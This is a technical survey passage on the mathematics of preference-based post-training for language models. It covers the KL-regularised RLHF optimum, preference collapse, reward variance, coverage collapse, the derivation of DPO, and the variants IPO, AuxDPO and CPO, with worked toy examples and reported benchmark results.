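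In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) call the behaviours a model can produce within a practical budget its *accessible support*. In their terms, training *elicits* a capability when it makes accessible behaviours more reliable, and *creates* one when it makes new behaviours accessible. They divide behaviours into those the model produces routinely, those it produces only occasionally, those that require a series of unlikely steps, and those outside its support. Reweighting explains improvements in the first two cases, but the last two need more than that, such as demonstrations from a stronger model, search or tool use.

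Reweighting alone can look like a new ability. For two responses y and y',

log [π*(y|x) / π*(y'|x)] = log [π_ref(y|x) / π_ref(y'|x)] + [r(x,y) − r(x,y')] / β.

Suppose y starts out a million times rarer than y' but has a reward 1.38 higher, so under Bradley-Terry raters prefer it 80% of the time. Lowering β only multiplies the probability of y relative to y' by a larger factor, but the change is abrupt. At β = 0.2, y is still a thousand times rarer than y'. At β = 0.1 the two are equally likely, and at β = 0.05 y is a million times more likely.

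*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) shows that if all rewards lie between −B and B, no response's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of e^(2B/β). With B = 1, the limit is 7.4 at β = 1 but 485 million at β = 0.1. The formula therefore hardly constrains the policy when the penalty is weak. Training constrains it more tightly, because it learns from responses the policy samples.

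Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured this constraint on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They gave each model, before and after reinforcement learning, up to thousands of attempts at each question and recorded which questions it solved at least once. In six comparisons of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the trained models could still solve 93–99% of the questions that the original models solved. At most 2% of the questions the trained models solved were ones the original models had not.

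Training mostly made answers more reliable. On a set of hard graph-colouring problems, one model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts it solved every problem both before and after training. Some abilities also disappeared. After training, one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models solved 48 questions it hadn't solved before, but failed 175 that it had. It had plenty of room to improve, since it solved another 793 questions neither before nor after training.

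The losses are harder to explain than the lack of gains. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimal policy never makes a correct answer less likely than it was before training. If the reward is right about the lost questions, the objective can't be responsible for losing them. The losses must come from how training approaches the optimum, or from how changes learned on one prompt affect others.

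*Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) provides some evidence of spillover. Training a model to follow instructions made correct solutions to mathematics problems harder to find by sampling, and this also limited what the model could learn from later mathematics training. Penalising departures from a reference policy preserved only part of what the model would otherwise have lost.

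Imitation seems less restrictive. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same dataset in two ways. Supervised training maintained or increased the number of questions the model could solve on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. This fits Li and Liu's account, since demonstrations can contain solutions that the model would rarely find alone. But all these experiments used checkable tasks instead of human preferences. Preference training more often concerns tone, format or caution, which a pretrained model can usually vary already, so the limits on reweighting probably matter less there.

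### How the penalty passes on the reference policy's bias

If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference policy, because reweighting multiplies both by the same factor. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that the ratio is also preserved when the penalty measures the divergence in the other direction, from the reference policy to the new one.

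This is useful when the reference policy behaves well, but Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, argue that it distorts answers to questions of taste. Suppose people ask a chatbot to suggest a drink. The reference policy suggests coffee 90% of the time and tea 10%, but 70% of raters prefer tea, and the reward model captures this split perfectly. As in the sycophancy example, the optimal policy raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β and multiplies the result by the reference odds. At β = 1, the odds of suggesting coffee become 9 × 3/7 ≈ 3.9, so the trained model suggests coffee 79% of the time even though most raters prefer tea. If the reference policy had suggested coffee 99% of the time, the trained model would suggest it 98% of the time.

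A weaker penalty reduces the reference policy's influence but exaggerates the majority's. At β = 0.1, the model that started at 90% suggests coffee only 0.2% of the time, although 30% of raters prefer it. A β of about 0.28 would reproduce the 70–30 split, but a question with a different reference probability would need a different β. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the policy virtually ignores a minority's preferences, *preference collapse*. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the bias.

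Their correction changes the target. They want the policy to give each response with probability

e^(r(x,y)) / Σ_y' e^(r(x,y')),

which makes the ratio between any two responses equal the odds with which raters choose between them. They prove that, among regularisers that depend only on the prompt and the response's probability, the one that produces this target is −log π(y|x), up to terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over responses, it is the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how varied its responses are. The new objective therefore rewards variety instead of closeness to the reference policy. It is equivalent to ordinary RLHF with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives every possible response the same probability.

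That equivalence also shows the problem with the pure entropy objective, because nearly every possible sequence of tokens is gibberish. When Xiao and colleagues used this objective to train OPT-1.3B, a small open model, the model's perplexity was above 2,300, compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is to a model, and a value this high meant the output no longer read like human writing. They therefore applied the entropy term only to responses that are reasonably likely under the reference policy, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

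To test this version, they generated pairs of responses and compared the policy's relative probabilities with the reward model's predicted preferences. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, while perplexity rose slightly. The match improved but is still poor. A policy that put all its probability on one response when the reward model was evenly split would have a divergence of 0.69. A divergence of 1.57 corresponds to putting all the probability on a response that the reward model gives only a 21% chance of being preferred. The corrected OPT models also had lower entropy than the ordinary ones, which is odd because the method is meant to encourage variety.

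The test may also exaggerate the bias. Xiao and colleagues found that the reference policy usually gave one response in a pair nearly all the probability, and they suggest that differences in length may be responsible. A long response has a low probability because its probability is the product of many token probabilities. To find out whether a chatbot favours coffee, one would add up the probabilities of all the ways it might suggest coffee, and the imbalance between two sentences is weak evidence about that total. The argument about the formula still applies to the totals, but they may be much less imbalanced.

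Matching raters' choices is also the wrong aim for many prompts. In the example of the South African president, the target policy would still name Zuma 9% of the time. Xiao and colleagues recognise this and intend their target for prompts with no single correct answer.

### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers can't calculate the optimal policy directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible sequences of 100 tokens. Developers instead adjust the network's parameters in small steps, and the derivation doesn't guarantee that these steps reach the optimum.

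Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated how far PPO and GRPO (a similar algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt) fall short of the optimum. The gain at the optimum depends only on the reference policy and the reward, so they could estimate it from samples before any training. On a safety task and a summarisation task, both algorithms gained substantially less reward than the optimum at the same KL divergence. *Best-of-N sampling*, which generates N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the optimum. The estimate is least reliable far from the reference policy, because an estimate from n samples can't show a divergence greater than log n. But this would tend to make the estimated optimum too low, so it doesn't explain the shortfall.

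One cause may be the reward model. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study *policy gradient* methods, the family that includes PPO. Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable score for each response. When the policy raises the score of y slightly, expected reward changes at the rate

π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − average reward].

If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, these rates are all close to zero and give training almost no guidance. Suppose a reward model scores the three answers about the president at 1.98, 1.99 and 2.00, and gives low scores only to gibberish that the policy never writes. It ranks the answers perfectly, but the rates are a hundred times smaller than with scores of 0, 1 and 2.

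The theorem concerns the *reward variance*, the variance of the reward across responses sampled from the current policy. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the initial reward variance averaged over the training prompts. They show that when this variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly during training, because the higher derivatives are small too. The result covers any ordinary language model and both the true and learned rewards.

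*Accuracy*, the usual measure of a reward model, is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly, so it ignores how far apart the scores in each pair are. For policies with a separate score for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve it quickly. The inaccurate model can do this by scoring one good response far above all the others. They also prove that which of two reward models works better can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to the responses that one policy tends to produce but similar scores to those of another.

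The experiments matter because these proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps. Razin and colleagues took an existing reward model as the "true" reward and used it to label preference data. They then trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps between the true reward's values, which kept the ranking perfect but lowered the variance. They put all the rewards on a common scale and used them to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The table shows some of the rewards.

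| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an even mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

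Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy.

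The negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy hurts, because there were only a handful of reward models and one was designed to be perfectly accurate but hard to learn from. With longer training, the learned reward models stopped improving the true reward sooner, and some eventually made it worse. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and these gains didn't carry over to the true reward. The best of the four varied between language models, as the theory predicts.

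Low reward variance also limits how much reward the optimal policy can gain over the reference policy. When the two policies are close, this gain is roughly the reward variance divided by β, so compressing the reward reduces the gain even for a perfect optimiser. Developers could lower β to compensate. Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem because it uses only the ranking of the responses, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

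### Coverage collapse and reference resets

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, even when the reward has clear gaps, training can make a policy's *response coverage* exponentially worse while expected reward rises at every step. They measure response coverage by the average number of samples needed to see an optimal response, so a lower number means better coverage.

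The rates of change given earlier show how this can begin. Suppose the policy gives the plain answer (Ramaphosa) 70% of the time, the best answer (Ramaphosa, with advice to check) 10% of the time, and Zuma 20% of the time, with rewards of 1.8, 2 and 0. The average reward is 1.46, so the plain answer's score rises at a rate of 0.7 × (1.8 − 1.46) ≈ 0.24, but the best answer's score rises at only 0.1 × (2 − 1.46) ≈ 0.05, because the policy rarely gives it. After one step with a learning rate of 1, the plain answer has risen to 78% and the best answer has fallen to 9%, even though expected reward has risen from 1.46 to 1.58. The optimal policy at β = 1 would instead have raised the best answer to 14%.

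Huang and colleagues construct a case in which this continues until the policy almost never gives the best response. The starting policy needs at most six samples on average to produce an optimal response, so best-of-N sampling would find one within a few attempts. Yet gradient ascent on the usual objective needs a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε to come within ε of the highest possible reward. Once the policy has almost stopped giving the best response, the gradient does almost nothing to make that response more likely again.

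The result holds with exact gradients and any KL weight. The penalty has no effect on the first step because its gradient is zero when the policy equals the reference. On later steps, the penalty must be weak for the policy to get close to the highest reward, but a weak penalty allows the probability of the best response to collapse before counteracting the decline.

Their remedy is to keep the penalty strong and periodically reset the reference policy to the current one. If training solved each round exactly, the policy after t rounds would be proportional to

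π_ref(y|x) · e^(t · r(x,y)/β).

Two rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same policy as one round at β = 0.5, which is shown in the last column of the first table. After t rounds, the policy's reward is at most (β/t) log C below the highest reward, where C is the starting policy's response coverage. Each round requires only a small change, which keeps the policy in a region where the gradient is informative.

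In practice, training solves each round only approximately, and the errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that the method still works if each round ends close enough to its target. They also show that simplified versions of PPO and GRPO can meet this condition in a number of steps that grows polynomially, instead of exponentially, as ε shrinks. The second proof assumes that training adjusts only a final layer on top of fixed features and that the reward is linear in those features, but large language models satisfy neither assumption exactly.

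In practice, resets don't seem to prevent every loss. The 1.5-billion-parameter model that lost 175 questions in Wu and colleagues' study was trained with ProRL, which combines a KL penalty with periodic resets. This result is consistent with the theorem, which allows the probability of an optimal response to halve and permits exceptions on some prompts (up to about a fifth of them after 100 rounds). Resets also let the policy drift as far from the original model as the reward pushes it, which is a serious drawback if the reward is wrong.

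## Direct preference optimisation: the same optimum without a reward model

RLHF uses a reward to find a policy. The formula for the optimal policy can also be inverted to find the reward for which a given policy would be optimal. DPO uses this inversion to train the policy directly on the comparisons, and under certain conditions it has the same optimum as RLHF.

### The derivation

Rearranged for the reward, the optimal-policy formula from the previous section is

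r(x,y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Nobody can calculate Z(x), but the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). Subtracting one from the other removes it:

P(y preferred to y' | x) = σ( β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − β log [π*(y'|x) / π_ref(y'|x)] ).

Everything on the right is a probability that a language model can calculate. DPO replaces π* with the policy in training, π, and looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. When a rater has chosen y_w over y_l, the loss is

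−log σ(h), where h = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's *implicit reward*, and h is the gap between the implicit rewards of the two responses. In the earlier example about the South African president, the optimal policy at β = 1 raised the probability of the best answer from 0.10 to 0.343 and cut that of the Zuma answer from 0.60 to 0.279. Their implicit rewards are log 3.43 ≈ 1.23 and log 0.465 ≈ −0.77. The gap is 2, the same as the gap between the true rewards.

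### When the two methods agree

Rafailov and colleagues proved that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues show that this holds even when preferences don't follow that model (*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, 2024).

For any reward r, let π_r be its optimal policy. The implicit reward of π_r differs from r only by a constant for each prompt, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the reward-model loss of r. Every policy that can give the same responses as the reference policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the optimal policy for the reward with the lowest reward-model loss. Both methods have this same optimum even if the Bradley-Terry model is false, but the best-fitting reward may then be a poor description of what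 raters want.

The argument also requires that the loss has a minimum, that the network can represent the optimal policy, that training finds this policy, and that the comparisons cover the possible responses.

Coverage matters because the loss depends only on the responses in the data. Suppose raters compare only the Zuma answer with the plain Ramaphosa answer. At β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the plain answer is 1.36 times as likely as the Zuma answer. A policy that gives only these two answers has the same loss as one that writes gibberish 99% of the time, if both keep this ratio. Azar and colleagues give a similar example for a method of their own.

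A reward model would learn nothing about the gibberish from these comparisons either. But RLHF applies its KL penalty to responses that the policy generates during training, so drifting towards gibberish has a cost. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, summarise a theorem by Song and colleagues on this difference. Methods like DPO need data that cover the responses of every policy training might reach, while reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs data that cover only those of the optimal policy. (A later section considers how much this explains of RLHF's advantage in practice.)

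### Near-certain preferences

If every rater prefers y to y', no finite reward gap h fits the data, because σ(h) reaches 1 only when h is infinite. The DPO loss keeps falling as the policy makes y' rarer, so the probability of y' approaches zero whatever the value of β. The KL penalty therefore has less effect as preferences become more certain.

Small samples make preferences look more certain than they are. If 80% of people prefer y, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time. With the usual one rater per pair, every recorded preference looks certain.

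In theory, RLHF has the same problem. Azar and colleagues argue that it does better in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps the gaps between its rewards finite and lets the KL penalty work as intended. DPO has no separate reward model to regularise, although developers can stop training early.

Their remedy starts from a more general objective. Let y be a response from the policy and y' a response from the distribution that generated the comparison data. The policy maximises

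E[Ψ(P(y preferred to y' | x))] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. If Ψ is the log-odds and Bradley-Terry holds, this has the same optimum as RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a preference from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 91%. *Identity preference optimisation* (IPO) uses the probability itself, which can't exceed 1, so the penalty always matters.

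At the optimum for IPO, the log-ratio gap h/β between two responses equals the difference between their average win rates, divided by β. IPO can estimate this from single comparisons by counting each one in both directions, which gives a target of 1/β in one direction and 0 in the other. Up to a constant factor, this is equivalent to minimising

(h/β − 1/(2β))².

Widening the gap between a winner and a loser always lowers DPO's loss, but it raises IPO's loss once the gap passes 1/(2β). Suppose there are two responses, the reference policy gives each half the time, and everyone prefers the first. A policy trained with IPO will give the first response with probability σ(1/(2β)), which is 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. With DPO, the probability approaches 100% in both cases.

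Azar and colleagues also simulated 1,000 equally good responses with only 1,000 random comparisons between them. The correct policy was to keep giving every response equally often. DPO concentrated on a few responses that happened to win and pushed the probabilities of some that lost down to about e^(−57), and a stronger penalty barely helped. IPO also did badly when the penalty was weak, but it stayed close to the correct policy when the penalty was strong.

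These are toy problems, and results with language models are less favourable to IPO. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates of 21.5% for IPO and 24.6% for DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers.

IPO also mainly changes how far the policy moves, rather than which responses it favours. When raters compare all pairs equally often, IPO favours responses with high average win rates, and the Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses in the same order (the Borda count discussed earlier). Azar and colleagues report an example with four responses in which the methods disagree. IPO favours the response that beats each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favours one that loses to two of the others but beats the third 99% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons and unlimited data, DPO should favour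 the same response as IPO, so the disagreement presumably comes from how they sampled the data or trained the policy.

### When the network cannot represent the optimal policy

The equivalence proof assumes the policy can give each response any probability. But a real network has a limited number of parameters, and changing the probability of one response changes others. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that this limit affects DPO differently from RLHF.

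They treat a reward function as a point in a space with one dimension for every prompt-response pair. Each policy the network can represent has an implicit reward, and these rewards form a surface with no more dimensions than the network has parameters. If preferences follow Bradley-Terry and the true reward lies on the surface, DPO finds it. Otherwise, DPO finds the closest point on the surface, in the same KL sense described earlier for reward models. The closest point again depends on how often raters compare each pair of responses, but here the only rewards available are those implied by policies the network can represent.

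In their example, a policy has one adjustable parameter, θ, and three possible responses, which here can be the three answers about the president. Suppose the policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, and that θ controls how often it includes the caveat. Against the Zuma answer, θ multiplies the odds of the plain Ramaphosa answer by e^θ and divides the odds of the best answer, which includes the caveat, by e^θ. The implicit rewards of the plain, best and Zuma answers are then βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0, and no value of θ can match them.

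If nearly all the comparisons are between the plain answer and the Zuma answer, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match that gap. This makes the best answer the least likely. If nearly all the comparisons are instead between the plain and best answers, DPO turns the dial the other way. At β = 1, the results are:

| Policy | Plain answer | Best answer | Zuma answer | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
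| Before training | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly plain against Zuma | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly plain against best | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 1.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 1.42 |

DPO can therefore leave the policy worse than it was before training, even with unlimited data, perfect optimisation and raters who follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Full coverage doesn't prevent this either, since the reference policy here gives each of the three answers a third of the time. RLHF with an accurate reward can't lower expected reward, because keeping the reference policy is an option and incurs no penalty. RLHF's reward model is a separate network, so the policy's limitations don't distort the reward.

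Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. When β is large, the reward affects the best policy RLHF can reach only through its product with the gradient of log π_ref, averaged over the reference policy's responses. Adding a correction δ to the reward therefore does not change that policy if the product of δ and the same gradient averages to zero. AuxDPO gives each response in the data its own adjustable δ, adds it to the implicit reward during training, and penalises corrections that would change the average.

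For the caveat dial, the plain and best answers must therefore receive the same correction. Up to a constant, the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0 can then be split in only one way, into implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 and corrections of 1.5, 1.5 and 0. The dial turns towards the best answer regardless of which pairs raters compare most often. At β = 1 the expected reward is 1.20, higher than before training but lower than RLHF's 1.42, because the method approximates RLHF closely only when β is large.

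They also tested AuxDPO on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, the model answered 39.3% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge across many subjects. It scored 27.1% after DPO, 31.7% after IPO and 25.4% before training. When trained on MMLU-Pro questions, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO.

It's not clear that AuxDPO does better for the reason the theory gives. Gopalan and colleagues note that a network usually has far more parameters than the dataset has comparisons. The gradients for different responses are then probably linearly independent, so satisfying the constraint exactly on the training data would force every correction to zero, which gives ordinary DPO. AuxDPO would then differ from DPO only because its constraint is a soft penalty. The corrections may help by absorbing noisy labels, which would address overfitting rather than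 a policy class that is too small. A network this large can probably fit most of its training comparisons, so its limitations may matter more for how it generalises to other prompts.

### Preferences that fit no reward

Wills and colleagues study a problem that arises when preferences fail the triangle test described earlier, and that a larger network can't solve. They measure the failure by the *triangle-curl*, I, which is the square of the sum in that test, averaged over prompts and over three responses drawn independently for each prompt.

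The *excess loss* of a policy is its DPO loss minus the loss of an ideal predictor that could give every pair its own probability. Wills and colleagues prove that the lowest excess loss a network can achieve is at most

(approximation error)/8 + I/24.

The approximation error measures how closely the network can match the part of the log-odds that fits a reward. A larger network can make this error as small as we like, but it doesn't change I. If all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²I/6.

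In the earlier cycle, where each of three responses beats the next 70% of the time, the sum is 2.54. Three random draws are all different two-ninths of the time, and the sum is zero otherwise, so I is 2.54² × 2/9 ≈ 1.44. This gives a lower bound of about 0.02 and an upper bound of 0.060 on the excess loss. The upper bound is quite tight here, because the best available fit, which predicts an even split for every pair, has an excess loss of 0.055. RLHF does no better than DPO in this respect, because its reward model also predicts choices from differences in reward.

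A low loss matters only if it leads to better behaviour. Wills and colleagues therefore connect the loss to *contextual preference accuracy*, the rate at which a policy's changes agree with raters' choices. A change agrees with a choice if it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other one than it was under the reference policy. They use standard results on logistic loss to show that

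best possible accuracy − the policy's accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss).

This is a *calibration inequality*, which turns a bound on the training loss into a bound on the quantity of interest. It is fairly loose. To guarantee accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible, the excess loss must be at most 0.005. In the cycle, the inequality allows a shortfall of 33 points, but the actual shortfall is 13.

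Even perfect contextual preference accuracy guarantees little about what the policy will write. A policy that raises the odds of a good answer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 counts as correct but still almost always gives the bad answer. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses in a pair can also become less likely while their ratio improves.

### Must the optimal policy favour the better response?

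Yang and colleagues claim that the equivalence between DPO and RLHF has a hidden condition: for every comparison in the data, the optimal RLHF policy must give the preferred response more often than the rejected one. By the formula for the optimal policy, this requires

log [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] > −[r*(x,y_w) − r*(x,y_l)] / β.

This condition fails when a strong penalty holds the policy close to a bad reference policy. They conclude that DPO and RLHF then optimise fundamentally different objectives.

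This conclusion doesn't follow from the algebra. Suppose the reference policy gives the better response 10% of the time and the worse one 90%. If the reward gap is 1, raters choose the better response 73% of the time. With β = 1, RLHF multiplies the odds of the better response by e, from 0.11 to 0.30. The optimal policy therefore gives the better response only 23% of the time, which violates the condition.

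With these raters, the average DPO loss is

−0.73 log σ(h) − 0.27 log σ(−h),

which is lowest at h = 1. DPO therefore also multiplies the odds by e and gives the better response 23% of the time. The two optima coincide, as the general proof says they must when the policy is unrestricted.

Yang and colleagues conclude instead that the RLHF policy can't be optimal for DPO. They treat the preferred response as the winner in every record of the pair, so increasing h always lowers the loss. In the example, increasing h from 1 to 1.2 would lower it from 0.313 to 0.263. But under Bradley-Terry, 27% of the records have the opposite label, and when we include them, the same change raises the average loss from 0.582 to 0.586.

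If raters really were unanimous, DPO would have no finite optimum, the problem Azar and colleagues identified. This problem would arise whether or not the optimal policy favoured the better response, so the proposed condition makes no difference in that case either. Yang and colleagues accept in their appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

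They also point out, correctly and more usefully, that a policy can lower its DPO loss and still favour the worse response, as the policy in the example does. The same can happen in RLHF, because its objective trades reward against closeness to the reference policy. So neither method always makes the preferred response the more likely one.

The condition failed for 45.5% of the comparisons they checked, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct and β = 0.1. This figure probably exaggerates the practical problem. The log-ratio between the two responses' probabilities had a very large standard deviation, about 47, and differences in length could easily account for much of it. A long, good answer can be far less probable than a short, bad one even if the model usually answers well. The average correction from the reward was only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.02 at β = 0.1. On the Bradley-Terry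 scale, a gap that small would mean raters were almost evenly split, so the rewards were probably on a different scale.

Their alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), subtracts a margin from h in the loss, so the policy must favour the preferred response more strongly to reach the same loss. CPO scored 32.6% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark of chatbot answers, compared with DPO's 28.9%. The advantage was greater when they deliberately worsened the reference policy by training it to imitate rejected answers from part of the dataset. When they used 20% of the data this way, CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% and DPO's was 17.2%.

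These results suggest that a margin helps when the reference policy is poor. They don't show that DPO has a different optimum from RLHF, and CPO is designed to have a different optimum from both. The published margin is proportional to the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. For a response with a probability of one in a billion, the margin would be in the hundreds of millions at the recommended setting, so the implementation presumably rescales it.

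### Why some preferences are learned first

The optimum doesn't tell us what a policy learns along the way, and developers often stop after one or two passes through the data. For a single comparison, gradient descent on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

β · σ(−h) · [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)].

At the start of training, h is zero, so the weight σ(−h) is 0.5 for every comparison. The sizes and directions of the gradients therefore determine what the policy learns first, regardless of how much people care about each comparison.

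Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, analyse a simple case in which a model learns to say whether it would make a given statement. Their data cover many personality traits and beliefs, each with 500 statements the model should answer "Yes" to and 500 it should answer "No" to. They call a trait or belief more *distinguishable* when the model's average internal representations of the two groups are further apart. Agreeableness, for example, was more distinguishable than belief in total utilitarianism.

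Let b_i be the difference between the two average representations for behaviour i. If only the model's final layer is trainable, the first DPO update is proportional to the average of these differences, b̄, and the average improvement on behaviour i is proportional to b̄ · b_i. Suppose two behaviours have differences (3, 0) and (0, 1). The average is then (1.5, 0.5), and the improvements are proportional to 4.5 and 0.5, so the more distinguishable behaviour improves nine times as fast, even if the other matters more. If the two differences point in nearly opposite directions, the first update can make the less distinguishable behaviour worse.

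Im and Li also prove an upper limit on how far the final layer can move after a given number of steps, and the limit is higher for more distinguishable behaviours. This doesn't prove that those behaviours improve faster, but the experiments support that conclusion. When they trained all the parameters of Llama-2-7B, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable of five behaviours, and they saw a similar pattern with Mistral-7B.

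Training also made the "Yes" and "No" statements easier to tell apart, which made the preferences easier to reverse. When Im and Li swapped the labels and trained again, models that had already been through DPO learned the reversed preferences faster than the original model did. This suggests that preference training can make a model easier to retrain for bad behaviour. But the main experiments used one-word answers, and Im and Li caution that their theory may not apply to other training methods.

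The shrinking weight σ(−h) also slows the correction of bad reference policies. In the data from Yang and colleagues, a comparison one standard deviation below zero has a reference log-ratio of −47. At β = 0.1, the policy becomes equally likely to give either response only when h reaches 4.7. By then, the weight has fallen from 0.5 to below 0.01, so training may stop long before the policy favours the preferred response.

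### How both responses can become less likely

DPO's loss depends on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected response's, so it can fall while both probabilities fall. Suppose the reference policy assigns 40% probability to the preferred response, 40% to the rejected one and 20% to all others. If training changes these figures to 20%, 5% and 75%, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.22, even though the preferred response is now half as likely.

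This can happen because the two responses share parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of their log-probabilities. After a small step, the log-probability of the preferred response changes in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l,

and that of the rejected response in proportion to g_w · g_l − ‖g_l‖². If g_w is (1, 0) and g_l is (2, 1), the changes are −1 and −3. Pushing down the rejected response drags the preferred one down with it, and the ratio still improves. This is most likely when the responses have much in common, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem that differ in one step.

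Researchers call this *likelihood displacement*, and Gopalan and colleagues cite several earlier papers on it. Their own example is more extreme because, at the exact minimum of the loss, the best answer becomes less likely and a worse one becomes more likely.

Even under the optimal policy, a good answer can lose probability to a better one, as the plain Ramaphosa answer did earlier, so a fall in the preferred response's probability isn't always a fault. It depends on which responses gain that probability. If raters never compared those responses with anything, the DPO loss is the same whether they are better answers or gibberish.

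Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separated the part of each DPO update that raises preferred responses from the part that lowers rejected ones. They trained a model to the end and recorded its answers to new prompts. Then, at earlier checkpoints, they used gradients to estimate whether each part of the update made those answers more or less likely.

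For Pythia-2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, raising the probability of preferred responses accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers on new prompts from the same dataset. On prompts from HH-RLHF, raising the probability of preferred responses moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while lowering the probability of rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Qwen3-1.7B showed a similar effect late in training.

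Lowering the probability of rejected responses therefore seems to remove bad answers and, late in training, also to influence what the model says on less familiar prompts. The measure can't show whether this influence is beneficial, because it uses the model's final answers as its target, good or bad. Wang and colleagues did find that adjusting the strength of the two parts during training improved results in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use.

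## Accounts that need no reward function: win rates, games and target distributions

DPO doesn't need a separate reward model, but its derivation still starts from a reward function. Some theorists instead ask how to score a policy using only the comparisons, others look for a policy that no other policy can beat, and others treat the comparisons as evidence about an ideal language model.

### Win rate as the only score the data support

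Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, start from the prompts, response pairs and choices in a preference dataset. Here p(y,y') is the probability that a rater prefers response y to y' on a given prompt. They score a policy against an *anchor*, a distribution of rival responses such as those of the reference policy, and impose two requirements on the score.

One requirement is that the score rises with p(y,y₀) when there is a single prompt, the policy always gives y and the anchor always gives y₀. The other is that scores are averaged by frequency. If a policy behaves like π₁ 30% of the time and like π₂ otherwise, its score must be 0.3 times the score of π₁ plus 0.7 times that of π₂. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of anchors.

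They prove that the only scores meeting both requirements have the form

E[h(p(y,y₀))],

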